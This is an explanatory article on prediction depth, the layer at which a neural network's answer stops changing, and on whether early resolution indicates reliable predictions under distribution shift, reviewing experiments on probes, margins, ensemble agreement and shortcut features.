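# Prediction depth and early resolution as signs of reliable neural network predictions under distribution shift

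## What prediction depth measures and what counts as reliability

Prediction depth measures how many layers into a neural network the answer to a given input stops changing. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced it to score how difficult an input is for a network. In experiments with image classifiers, some images reached their final class after a layer or two, while others changed class until the last layer. On new images of the same kind as the training data, answers that settled early were also correct more often.

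A neural network in use often receives inputs that differ from its training data. This is called distribution shift, and it usually raises error rates. The correct labels aren't available at that point, so a sign of which predictions are still reliable would be valuable. Early resolution, meaning a low prediction depth, is a candidate. It may indicate that the input is easy and typical, and the answer therefore reliable. It may instead indicate that the network is using a shortcut, a feature that is easy to learn and predicts the label in training but fails after a shift. Early resolution may also add little to the confidence score the network already outputs. Most direct measurements of prediction depth come from unshifted data, so much of the case for or against it under shift is extrapolation.

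### From an input to a class

A neural network classifier is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer turns the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a list of numbers, and each later layer turns the previous layer's list into a new one. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations. Each layer has adjustable weights, which training changes a little at a time until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of examples.

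The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. For class *c* with logit z_c, it gives p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j), where the sum runs over all the classes. If the logits are 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for horse, the softmax gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the network predicts dog.

Final-layer confidence is any score computed from these last outputs. The most familiar is the largest softmax probability, here 0.867. The output margin is the gap between the two largest logits, here 2. The entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread across the classes. The softmax formula does not guarantee that a network which outputs 0.867 will be right 87 per cent of the time.

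The network applies the softmax only after its last layer. To find out which class a middle layer's activations already indicate, a researcher has to attach a probe, a simple classifier that takes one layer's activations and returns a class. The probe does not alter the network or its output.

### The definition and one worked case

Baldock and colleagues used nearest-neighbour probes, which need no fitting. They ran the whole training set through the finished network and stored the activations at each chosen layer, together with the labels. For a new image, the probe at each layer finds the 30 training images with the closest activations and returns their most common label. Using 3, 10 or 30 neighbours changed the probes' accuracies about as little as training the network from a different random seed.

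The first probe, number 0, works on the raw input, and the last works on the softmax output. The placement of the probes in between depends on the network's design. VGG16, an image classifier built mostly from convolutions (layers that slide small filters across the picture), has a probe after each convolution, and depths can run from 0 to 14. ResNet18 groups its layers into blocks and has a probe at the end of each block. Depths from different designs are therefore not on the same scale, so Baldock and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 when they plotted one design against another.

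The depth of a prediction is the earliest layer *l* at which the probe and all later probes return the network's final class. If every probe returns that class, the depth is 0. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) write the same rule for another kind of probe as min{ℓ : ŷ(k) = ŷ(final) for all k ≥ ℓ}, where ŷ(k) is the class read at layer k. They call this stabilization depth, which is a convenient name for the general idea if "prediction depth" is kept for the nearest-neighbour version.

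Take a small network with six probes and an image whose final answer is dog.

| Probe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class returned | dog | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog |

The depth is easiest to find by working backward from the last probe. Probes 5, 4, 3 and 2 all agree with the final answer, dog, but probe 1 returned cat, so the depth is 2. Probe 0 also returned dog, but it does not count because the reading changed after it. If probe 5 and the final answer had both been cat, the depth would be 5, even though the first five readings would be the same.

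This calculation does not use the true label. If the picture shows a cat, the depth is still 2 and the network has been wrong since layer 2. Baldock and colleagues considered a definition based on the true label but dropped it because misclassified images would have needed a separate rule. A low depth therefore does not by definition mean that the prediction is correct, and whether the two go together has to be tested by experiment. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) gives a counterexample from ordinary, unshifted test images, in which VGG16 classified a truck without its cabin as a ship at a very low depth.

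Baldock and colleagues assign no depth to an input when the probe on the softmax output disagrees with the network itself, which happened for fewer than one image in ten thousand. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) wanted depths for networks still in training, where close votes are common, so they needed a broader rule for leaving depth undefined. They used 29 neighbours on two-class problems and treated a vote as invalid if the share for one class was within 0.1 of an even split. An invalid vote at any of the last three layers made the depth undefined. For large images, they also shrank the stored activations to an 8 by 8 grid before searching for neighbours. Meng and colleagues used an approximate search on compressed activations. These choices are sensible, but they mean that depths from different papers are not exactly comparable.

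### Why an early exit is something else

Early exit means stopping the computation at an intermediate layer and returning that layer's prediction, which saves time. The worked case shows why this is not an application of prediction depth, although it sounds like one.

Give the six-probe network a simple exit rule: stop as soon as one class holds at least 24 of the 30 votes. Say that probe 0 returns dog with 13 votes, so the computation goes on. Probe 1 returns cat with 26 votes. The rule stops there and outputs cat. Layers 2 to 5 never run, and nobody learns that the full network would have ended on dog. (A much laxer threshold would have stopped at probe 0 and matched the full network by luck.)

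Prediction depth is defined relative to the network's final answer, so it is known only after a full pass. An exit rule has to act before that answer exists, so it cannot use prediction depth, but it can use how lopsided the current vote is or whether the last few readings agree. Gong and colleagues likewise describe stabilization depth as "retrospective" and write that a practical early exit will need signals available during the computation.

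The dog, cat, dog pattern also occurs on ordinary data. Gong and colleagues studied TabPFN-3, a network that classifies rows of data tables, on 272 benchmark datasets with no deliberate shift. In 15.8 per cent of cases, the prediction left its eventual class and then came back. In 72.2 per cent, it reached that class early and stayed there.

An early-exit experiment tests a particular stopping rule with a particular threshold, so a poor result on corrupted images may be due to the threshold. Prediction depth saves no computation, because it requires the full pass and then a search through the training set at every layer. At deployment, it can therefore only be used to judge an answer the network has already given.

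### The choice of probe

Prediction depth uses nearest neighbours because a linear classifier, though faster and more common, can separate the training images too early in the network. Baldock and colleagues tried logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the convolutions of VGG16. After the first convolution it already separated the entire training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A depth based on such probes would have placed practically every training image at the very start of the network, so it could not have told them apart.

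The logistic regression perfectly separated the images it was fitted on using VGG16's first layer, but this did not show that the layer recognises dogs. A classifier with enough adjustable weights can find a boundary that happens to divide the images it was fitted on. When Baldock and colleagues fitted the regression on one half of the data and tested it on the other, the separation was no longer perfect. A nearest-neighbour probe has no weights to fit. It is accurate only where the network has already moved images of the same class close together, which is what they wanted to observe.

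Later work has used other probes, and each changes what "resolved" means. One method, the logit lens, applies the network's own final classification layer to the activations of a middle layer. It requires no fitting, but the final layer was trained on activations from the end of the network, and middle layers may encode information differently. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied the logit lens to a network that distinguishes two kinds of particle spray from a collider, top-quark jets and QCD jets. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen top jet ranks above a randomly chosen QCD jet, which is 0.5 for guessing. The complete network reached 0.979, but the logit lens gave 0.111 at the last layer of the network's main stack.

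Reversing every ranking would turn a value that far below 0.5 into 0.889, so the middle layer did contain the information, but the borrowed layer produced mostly reversed rankings from it. The paper warns against concluding that the middle layer lacks the information. A stabilization depth measured with this probe would be late for reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of the input.

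The usual remedy is to fit a separate predictor to each layer. The tuned lens, which *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes as a trained alternative to the logit lens, fits a linear map plus a constant at each layer to predict the network's final output. Beigelman and Freiman (2026), in *LogitDynamics*, instead fit linear heads to predict the true label, and compute a "commitment depth" from only the last several layers, scaled from 0 to 1. Both approaches give stabilization depths, but the two are not interchangeable. Some work uses the name "prediction depth" but measures it differently. For example, *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) reports a prediction depth for language models that tracks the model's top answer from layer to layer.

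*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) records the layer at which the correct class first emerges, which is easy to confuse with all of these quantities. Finding that layer requires the true label, and the measure ignores any later change of class. In the worked case, with dog as the true label, that layer is 0 and the prediction depth is 2.

Distribution shift makes it even harder to choose a probe. Baldock and colleagues' probes always take neighbours from the training images, whatever the new input looks like. Suppose a blurred photograph gets a high depth. The network may have needed its late layers to identify the object, or the blur may have moved the early activations away from all the stored training activations, so that the 30 nearest images were a more or less arbitrary sample. The depth alone does not show which explanation is right. Meng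 and colleagues display the distances to the neighbours beside each reading, which helps a user judge whether to believe it.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found this sort of failure in a different kind of probe, linear probes that estimate from a language model's activations whether its output is correct. Probes fitted on one kind of task did much worse on another, although new probes fitted on the second task could still work well. The information was still in the activations, but the old probes could no longer extract it. Applying this to nearest-neighbour probes on images is an extrapolation, but I know of no reason to expect them to avoid the problem, since their stored examples also come from the training distribution.

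### Kinds of shift

"Distribution shift" covers several situations, and prediction depth may behave differently in each. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes mainly between shifts that leave the correct label among the known classes and shifts that introduce new classes.

Corruption is the simplest shift to produce, because it only adds noise, blur or fog to a picture of the same object. Jaeger and colleagues use a standard set of 15 corruption types at 5 strengths. Probe 0 compares raw pixels, so a corruption can change the image's neighbours before the network computes anything. In a change of domain, the data come from a different source, such as a new hospital's scanner or drawings instead of photographs, and many properties usually change at once.

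A change in subgroup frequencies changes the mix of pictures a network sees, but not its prediction for any given picture. Suppose most bird pictures in training showed garden birds, and most in use show ostriches. If the network and its stored activations are unchanged, each ostrich picture has the same depth as it would have had before, and the network is right or wrong about it as before. In the extreme case, a subgroup is absent from training. Jaeger and colleagues call this a sub-class shift and give the example of a breed of ape that the classifier never saw. Baldock and colleagues mention changing subgroup frequencies when they discuss distribution shift, but only as a possible application of their method, and they measured no depths on shifted data.

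In a broken spurious correlation, a feature that correlated with the label in training no longer does so in the test data. Murali and colleagues formalise this with a hidden feature *s*, such as the background of a photograph. In training, *s* depends on the label *y* through P(s | y), as when cows mostly stand on grass and birds mostly appear over water. In the test data, *s* no longer depends on *y* and follows its own distribution P(s). The way label and background together produce an image stays the same. The network may still fail because it relied on the grass, even if the images are sharp and everything in them is familiar.

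New classes differ from other kinds of shift because the classifier has no correct label for them. If it was trained only on apes and bears, its probes will still label a photograph of a meerkat as ape or bear at every layer, and the rule will assign the photograph a prediction depth, which may be low.

### What "reliable" can mean

Error detection means ranking a network's predictions so that the wrong ones receive worse scores than the right ones. Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so 80 per cent of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Out-of-distribution detection means identifying unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. Jaeger and colleagues object to the common practice of testing methods on this last task while claiming to detect failures. A network may correctly classify a photo of a dog in light fog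 and misclassify an ordinary photo of a dog. A score that flags only the foggy photo would then detect the unfamiliar input but miss the error.

The most common metric for ranking is AUROC, which is the AUC described above with wrong and correct predictions in place of the two kinds of jet. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Ties are a problem for prediction depth because a single ResNet18 can produce only eleven depths, from 0 to 10, so many predictions share a value, while softmax probabilities almost never coincide.

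Beigelman and Freiman prefer AUCPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, when errors are rare. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong predictions that are flagged, and AUCPR summarises precision across the levels of recall. A random ranking scores about the error rate, so comparing AUCPR across datasets with different error rates can mislead. In Beigelman and Freiman's tests without a shift, softmax entropy scored 0.397 on CIFAR-100 and 0.704 on Places365. But the network was wrong on 6.91 per cent of CIFAR-100 and 44.5 per cent of Places365, so entropy did nearly six times as well as chance on CIFAR-100 and about 1.6 times as well on Places365. Comparing AUCPR before and after a shift has the same problem, because the shift raises the error rate.

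Expected calibration error measures the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its size. If a network gives 100 predictions a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70 right, that bin has a gap of 0.2. A network can rank its predictions well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, squaring every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged because it preserves their order, but it can make the calibration much worse. Prediction depth is not a probability, so calibrating it requires measuring on held-out data how often predictions at each depth are right. The result is useful after the shift only if those accuracies still hold.

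Many applications require a system to decide which predictions to keep. Coverage is the share it keeps after setting aside the least trusted ones, and risk is the error rate among those it keeps. If a hospital passes the most doubtful fifth of its scans to a doctor, its coverage is 80 per cent. Risk should fall as coverage falls. The area under the risk-coverage curve averages the risk over all cut-offs, so a smaller area is better. Jaeger and colleagues recommend this area as the main metric because it also reflects the classifier's accuracy. AUROC does not, so a method that makes the classifier less accurate can still score well on AUROC if the errors it adds are easy to detect.

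Any ranking metric depends heavily on which predictions are pooled. Suppose a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 clean images and 500 errors on 1,000 corrupted images, and a score only distinguishes corrupted images from clean ones. The score's AUROC for detecting errors is 0.78 on all 2,000 images, but 0.5, the chance level, on the corrupted images alone. Someone who already knows that the inputs have shifted and wants to know which predictions to believe needs the AUROC within the shifted inputs.

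## The case that early-resolved predictions are more reliable

Baldock and colleagues found that predictions that settled in early layers were more often correct, and that separately trained networks agreed on them more often. These predictions also had wider margins, so the input had to change more before the network switched to another class. A prediction with a wide margin, on which many networks agree, seems likely to survive some fog or blur. On this view, early-resolved predictions are the ones to keep when the inputs shift. However, all of these measurements come from unshifted images, and the claim about shifted images is inferred from them.

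### The 2021 experiments

Baldock and colleagues trained three network designs on four datasets. The designs were two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and a multilayer perceptron, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The perceptron had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in a hundred classes), Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers).

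For each of the twelve combinations, they trained 250 networks, each on a random 90 per cent of the training set. Each training image was held out from about 25 of these networks, which gave about 25 depths and 25 predictions for it. They also trained 25 networks per combination on the full training set, with different random seeds, and evaluated those on the separate test set.

These networks made many errors. ResNet18 reached 95 per cent accuracy on SVHN, 83 on CIFAR-10 and 56 on CIFAR-100. The perceptron reached only 59 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 29 on CIFAR-100. Baldock and colleagues did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of adding altered copies of the training images. They expected the same patterns in larger models and other tasks but left testing this to later work.

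Prediction depth was fairly stable from one training run to the next. If it varied at random, it would be useless as a sign of reliability. An image that resolved early in one network tended to resolve early in others, whether or not they shared the same design. Across designs, the correlation was stronger between the two convolutional networks than between VGG16 and the perceptron.

### Agreement between networks

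The central finding concerns consensus-consistency, the share of networks that give the majority answer. For an input x that none of r networks saw in training, it is

C*(x) = (1/r) Σ 1[y_m(x) = ŷ(x)],

where y_m(x) is the class that network m predicts, ŷ(x) is the most common of these classes, and 1[...] equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. If 20 of 25 networks return cat and 5 return dog, the consensus class is cat and C* is 0.8. The true label does not enter the formula (except that Baldock and colleagues used it to break ties).

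In plots of C* against each image's average depth, the points filled the region above a downward-sloping straight line, so C*(x) ≥ a − b·d(x), where d is the average depth and a and b depend on the dataset and the design. Nearly all the networks agree at low depths, where the line is high, but agreement can take almost any value at high depths, where the line is low. Late resolution therefore allows disagreement but does not imply it. The line describes the plots and was not derived from a theory of how networks learn.

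Baldock and colleagues reached this result after plotting depth against the share of networks that classified each image correctly. The plot had two straight boundaries that mirrored each other around one half, and the lower bound on agreement explains both. If the consensus class is correct, the share of correct networks equals C*, which cannot fall below the bound. If the consensus class is wrong, only the dissenting networks can be correct, so the share of correct networks is at most 1 − C*. For example, if 95 per cent of the networks agree on an image, either 95 per cent of them classify it correctly or at most 5 per cent do.

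One weakness of this plot is that the depths and the votes came from the same networks. Baldock and colleagues avoided this problem with the 25 ResNet18s trained on the full data. They took the depth of each test image from one network and the consensus-consistency from the other 24. Images with a lower depth in the one network had higher average agreement among the 24. This is useful because training an ensemble takes a lot of compute and many users have only one network. But the 25 networks had the same design and training data, so this test covers only disagreement due to the random seed.

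### Accuracy and the order of learning

Agreement matters to a user mainly if the predictions are also correct. Baldock and colleagues recorded an image's prediction depth and whether the prediction was right each time the image was held out of training. The share of correct predictions was higher at low depths than at high ones, and they report the same pattern for all the datasets and network designs they tested. This is the most direct evidence that early-resolved predictions are more reliable. The pattern holds on average, but some early-resolved predictions were confidently wrong. For example, the networks classified some birds in flight against a blue sky as aeroplanes.

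The network also tended to learn early-resolved predictions first. An image counts as learned at the training step after which its predicted class always matches the finished network's prediction. Prediction depth is defined the same way, with layers in place of training steps, and neither measure uses the true label. For held-out images in VGG16, Baldock and colleagues report that the correlation between prediction depth and the step at which an image was learned was 0.83 on CIFAR-100, 0.79 on Fashion MNIST, 0.77 on SVHN and 0.70 on CIFAR-10.

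A further experiment suggests why this might matter for reliability. Baldock and colleagues gave 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained VGG16 on the result. Early in training, the network assigned many of the mislabelled images to their true class, and only later fitted the random labels. The probes found the same sequence across the layers of the trained network. In earlier layers the mislabelled images lay among images of their true class, and in later layers, where the network fitted these exceptions, they moved to the class of their false label.

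If a network's answer is already fixed before the late layers, it probably rests on features that many training images share. Such features seem more likely to hold up in new data than details memorised from a few images. I think this is the best available explanation for why early-resolved predictions would be more reliable. Its weakness is that many training images can also share a misleading feature, such as a background.

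### Margins

The third finding concerns how far a prediction is from changing. The output margin measures this on the logits. The input margin measures it on the input, as the length of the smallest change that would alter the predicted class, in whatever direction does so most efficiently. Finding it exactly is hard, so Baldock and colleagues used a linear estimate:

γ ≈ min over j ≠ i of |z_i − z_j| / ‖∇_x(z_i − z_j)‖.

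Here i is the predicted class, and the denominator measures how fast the gap between the two logits changes with the input. If the dog logit is 2 higher than the cat logit, and the gap can shrink by at most 4 per unit of change in the picture, the estimated distance to cat is 0.5. The formula takes the smallest such distance over all the other classes.

For 25 VGG16 networks and the CIFAR-10 test images, average prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin and −0.69 with that of the input margin. These correlations are strong for a measure as coarse as depth, and a linear fit on depth accounts for about half of the variation in each log margin. Baldock and colleagues found that margins varied more among images with low depths than among those with high depths, so an individual early-resolved prediction may have a margin well below the average for its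 depth.

To illustrate how strong the link is, they trained networks without encouraging wide margins and looked at where the predictions settled. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the gap between the logits grows, even after the prediction is correct. They replaced it with a hinge loss, Σ max(0, z_j − z_i) over the classes j other than the labelled class i, which is zero once the labelled class has the largest logit. (The published formula has the two logits the other way round, but the text describes a loss that vanishes for correct predictions.) They also replaced stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches, with slow updates computed from the whole training set. Those updates took so much computation that they used only 4,096 images from two classes, horse and deer. They ran all four combinations of loss and optimiser on VGG16.

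| Loss | Updates from | Mean accuracy | Mean output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Small batches | 87.6% | 16 |
| Cross-entropy | Whole set | 86.7% | 11 |
| Hinge | Small batches | 83.9% | 0.06 |
| Hinge | Whole set | 69.5% | 0.0002 |

With both changes together, the margin was about 80,000 times smaller than under ordinary training, and the probes separated the classes only in the very last layers, which implies high prediction depths. Baldock and colleagues had predicted this, which supports a real connection between margins and depth.

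The other rows make the causal reading harder to support. Hinge loss with small batches reduced the margin more than 250-fold, but the late separation did not appear. Either the margin must become extremely small before prediction depth changes, or something else about the combined change caused the late separation. Low accuracy is one candidate. The network in the last row reached 69.5 per cent on a two-class problem where guessing gives 50, and its probes did only slightly better than those on an untrained network. A network that has learned few useful features may have tiny margins and late decisions for that reason alone. Baldock and colleagues acknowledge "many unknowns" and claim no more than the intervention and its outcome.

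The table gives only output margins, which depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies the output margin by ten but changes no prediction. The input margin also stays the same, because the numerator and denominator of its estimate grow by the same factor. An output margin of 0.0002 therefore does not by itself mean that a slight change to an image would flip the prediction. The experiment also includes no shifted images, and it compares differently trained networks, whereas a user wants to compare different inputs to one network.

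### From margins to robustness

Across many models, accuracy after a shift tends to rise linearly with accuracy before it, and earlier researchers had proposed that the difficulty of individual examples might explain this trend. In an appendix, Baldock and colleagues suggested that their richer account of difficulty could help with such explanations and with building more robust algorithms, but they made no stronger claim about shift. A theory based on difficulty would also have to explain why the trend is stronger in some cases than others. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that its strength depends considerably on the type of corruption, and that many corruptions follow the line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted versions of two standard image collections.

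A wide input margin can protect a prediction from distribution shift. Let x be a clean photograph and x + δ the same photograph in fog. If the true input margin at x is γ, the fog cannot change the predicted class when ‖δ‖ < γ. At deployment only the foggy photograph is available, but the same reasoning applies to its margin. If that margin is larger than ‖δ‖, the network would have given the clean photograph the same class, so the prediction is right exactly when the clean prediction would have been. Early-resolved predictions tend to have wider margins, so they should more often be protected in this way.

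The protection this gives depends on the size of δ, which a user does not know. δ can be large even when the corruption looks mild. A CIFAR photograph consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, random noise that changes each of them by about 0.04 has a length of about 0.04 × √3,072, or 2.2. Baldock and colleagues did not compare their margins with the lengths of common corruptions, so we cannot tell from their results how many predictions the guarantee would cover. A prediction outside the guarantee may still stay the same, because the input margin is measured in the most damaging direction, and fog or noise will usually change the image in a different direction. In that case, a wide margin suggests stability but does not prove it. For shifts such as a new hospital scanner or a fresh collection of photographs, there may be no clean original, in which case the argument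 about δ does not apply.

The claim that early-resolved predictions survive a shift is therefore limited to modest shifts. *ODP-Bench* (2025) offers only loosely related evidence, because it compares methods that estimate a model's accuracy on a whole unlabelled, shifted dataset and do not use prediction depth. One of these methods, NI, became less effective as corruptions of TinyImageNet and ImageNet became more severe. However, many of the methods worked on two other datasets with strong shifts, so a stronger shift does not always make such methods ineffective.

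A wide margin also does not show that an input resembles the training data. In a linear classifier, for example, the output margin can be proportional to the distance from the boundary between two classes. An input ten times as far from the boundary as any training image then has ten times the margin, even though the training data contained nothing like it. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports a related result for networks trained on partly corrupted images. The corrupted images had larger *maximum* margins than the clean ones, meaning that corruption had moved them farther from images with other labels and left more room for a wide margin. But the networks' actual margins were smaller for the corrupted images, which is more encouraging for the view. Since these networks had trained on the corruption, neither result settles what happens when a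 corruption is new.

Prediction depth has an advantage over margins because it includes some comparison with the training data. An input has a low depth only if the nearest training examples favour the same class in nearly every layer. An older method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, also uses this kind of comparison. As Baldock and colleagues describe it, the method counts how many neighbours across all the layers share the predicted label, and compares the count with those for held-out examples. It uses the result to estimate the probability that the prediction is correct and to identify out-of-distribution inputs. But the nearest neighbours of an unfamiliar input may still be distant, and depth alone does not reveal this.

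Even if wide margins did help under shift, depth would not automatically inherit the benefit. Two correlations do not simply combine into a third. If depth correlates with log margin at r and log margin correlates with some measure of survival at s, the correlation between depth and survival can lie anywhere in the range

rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the correlation between depth and margin (r) was −0.70. If, for illustration, the correlation between margin and survival (s) is 0.70, the correlation between depth and survival could be anything from −1.00 to about +0.02. It would be −0.49, near the middle of that range, if depth mattered only through the margin. Existing measurements do not determine where in the range the true value lies.

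### Agreement on shifted images

The argument from agreement has better evidence, because Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) tested a closely related argument on shifted data. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10, which are other image collections with the same ten classes. After 100 passes through the training data, average accuracy was 83 per cent on the ordinary test set, 71 on CIFAR-10.1, 69 on CIFAR-10.2 and 57 on CINIC-10.

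Şimşek and colleagues sorted the images by a "confusion score". After every pass through the training data, they averaged the class probabilities from an ensemble of ResNets and took the entropy of the average. The score is the mean of these entropies. It is low when the networks agree confidently on one class from early in training onward, and it requires no labels. In experiments without distribution shift, Baldock and colleagues found that low prediction depth was associated with both agreement between networks and early learning. It is reasonable to guess that early-resolved images would tend to have low confusion scores, but Şimşek and colleagues did not measure depth. They remark that it is unclear how to use prediction depth to compare architectures with very different numbers of layers.

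The results partly support the view. For images with low confusion scores, average error rates on the shifted collections were close to those on the ordinary test set. Most of the additional errors came from images with high scores, which were more common in the shifted collections. The mean score rose from 0.357 on the ordinary test set to 0.550, 0.538 and 0.640 on the three shifted collections.

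Şimşek and colleagues used this to predict accuracy under shift. They divided the scores into 40 bins, then measured the accuracy a_i in each bin on the ordinary test set and the share β_i of shifted images that fell in each. If a shift only changes how many images fall into each bin, accuracy after the shift should be Σ β_i a_i. The estimate was best for CIFAR-10.1 and worst for CINIC-10, which has the most incorrect labels. Entropies measured at the fifth pass gave the best estimates, while those from late in training overestimated accuracy on the shifted data.

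The same formula shows what the optimistic view would mean for prediction depth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 per cent of clean images resolve early, with 95 per cent accuracy, and the rest resolve late, with 65 per cent accuracy. Overall accuracy is 83 per cent. Now suppose a shift leaves only 40 per cent of images resolving early. If accuracy at each depth stays the same, overall accuracy falls to 77 per cent, but early-resolved predictions are still 95 per cent accurate. A weaker version of the view would allow accuracy to fall at every depth, as long as early-resolved predictions remained more accurate than late ones. Prediction depth could then be used to rank predictions by reliability, but not to assign each one a probability of being correct.

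Agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, however many networks are in the ensemble, because networks trained on the same data can learn the same misleading association and make the same mistake. Şimşek and colleagues found that the ensemble classified some aeroplanes over the sea as ships and some dogs with pointed ears as cats, all with low confusion scores. Some other apparent errors were correct classifications of mislabelled images, such as cars labelled as trucks. Someone had to look at the pictures to tell these cases apart, which Şimşek and colleagues describe as a fundamental limitation of their method.

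The relation between confusion score and error also depends on the kind of network. In ResNets and in LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, error rates were low for images with low confusion scores, but in plain feedforward networks, errors were spread more evenly over the range of scores. So a different kind of network may misclassify an image on which ResNets agree. Baldock and colleagues likewise compared prediction depth in one network with agreement among others of the same design.

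### Measurements of depth on shifted images

The obvious test is to run trained networks on CIFAR-10-C and plot accuracy against prediction depth for each type and strength of corruption. The plot would show whether early-resolved predictions are still more accurate among corrupted images, and whether they are as accurate as predictions on clean images at the same depth. Searches found no study that reports such a plot for CIFAR-10-C or any other shifted image set, which is surprising because the experiment would need no new training.

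The nearest direct measurement comes from medical imaging. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes how Boland and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish two classes, one on ordinary images and the other on images where an artificial mark, such as a small red square, appeared in only one class. They then ran both classifiers on the same test images, with the mark equally common in both classes, and compared their mean prediction depths using a standard significance test. This was a distribution shift for the classifier trained on marked images, because the mark no longer indicated the class.

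*There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* tests whether a shortcut lowers prediction depth, the opposite of what a supporter of early resolution would hope to find after a shift. Boland, Goatman and Tsaftaris summarize their results as a correlation between a shortcut's visual complexity, the depth at which its features appear in the network, and how far the network relies on it. A difference between two classifiers' mean depths can reveal that one of them uses a shortcut, but identifying which of its individual predictions are wrong would require the accuracy at each depth. The marks used as shortcuts were artificial, and the method needs a comparison dataset without the shortcut, which a hospital may not have. Murali and colleagues also relate depth to accuracy after a shortcut disappears, but they compare the average depth of whole datasets.

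*Corruption depth* (2024) introduces a similarly named quantity for ordinary image corruptions, the layer up to which a misclassification persists. It is meant to identify layers that could be pruned to make a network more robust. Because it is measured on misclassified images, it describes where errors occur inside the network. Judging reliability instead requires estimating the chance of error from a known depth.

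## The case that early resolution can signal a shortcut

A network may settle on a wrong answer as early as on a right one. Baldock and colleagues found a group of images whose predictions resolved early and were nearly always wrong. These images were a minority in the unshifted data they came from, so early-resolved predictions were still more accurate on average, but a shift could make such images common.

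### Images that look like a different class

Baldock and colleagues found the group by measuring two depths for every image. The training depth is the average across networks that had trained on the image with its label, and the held-out depth is the average across networks that had never seen it. The two depths were usually similar when the networks' majority answer matched the label, but they could differ widely when it did not.

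Images that "look like a different class" have a low prediction depth when they are held out of training and a high one when they are included in it. The birds against a blue sky that networks mistook for aeroplanes are an example. Networks trained on such a picture with the label "bird" grouped it with other birds only in their late layers.

These images behave much like easy ones in a network that was not trained on them. Baldock and colleagues followed the 100 most extreme CIFAR-10 images of each kind through ResNet18. In both groups, the probes favoured the eventual class from the start. Separately trained networks also agreed more on both groups than on ambiguous images. Only the training depth separates the two groups, and a user can't measure it for a new image because that requires the label and a network trained on the image.

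Some of these images are mislabelled, so a network that correctly recognises a ship labelled "truck" counts as wrong. The bird against the sky is a better example of a shortcut, because blue sky usually goes with aeroplanes.

### Easy features and harmful ones

Murali and colleagues start from the premise that a spurious feature, such as the background of a photograph, hurts a network only if it is easier to learn than the intended features. They add that early layers tend to learn easy features and that networks learn these features early in training. They therefore conjecture that a developer can detect harmful spurious features by watching the early layers during the first passes through the data.

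Their definition of "harmful" makes the comparison explicit. Let Ψ(X, y) be the difficulty of predicting label y from input X for a given network, measured for example by mean prediction depth. A spurious feature s is harmful if

Ψ(X, y) < Ψ(X, y | do(s)),

where do(s) means intervening on the training data to break the link between s and the label. For the cows on grass and the birds over water, the intervention would put both animals on both backgrounds equally often. If the task then becomes harder for the network, the background was a harmful feature. The inequality uses only training data, so the harm is potential until the correlation breaks in use.

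A feature that harms one network can be harmless to another. Suppose every even digit in training has a white patch at the bottom left and every odd digit has one at the bottom right. An ordinary multilayer perceptron can learn the patch's position, but a Deep Set network can't use this cue because it processes pieces of the image separately and combines them in a way that ignores position.

### One digit as the cue and as the task

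The Dominoes experiment tests the premise about difficulty. Murali and colleagues stacked two small pictures in each image, with the intended feature at the bottom and a cue that matched the label perfectly at the top. They trained ResNet18 networks on two classes at a time, then tested them with the top half blanked, which is a distribution shift. Results were averaged over four runs. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters. In "patched KMNIST", one of the two classes also has a white square in the corner.

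| Cue (mean depth) | Intended feature (mean depth) | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy with cue blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5.0) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5.0) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
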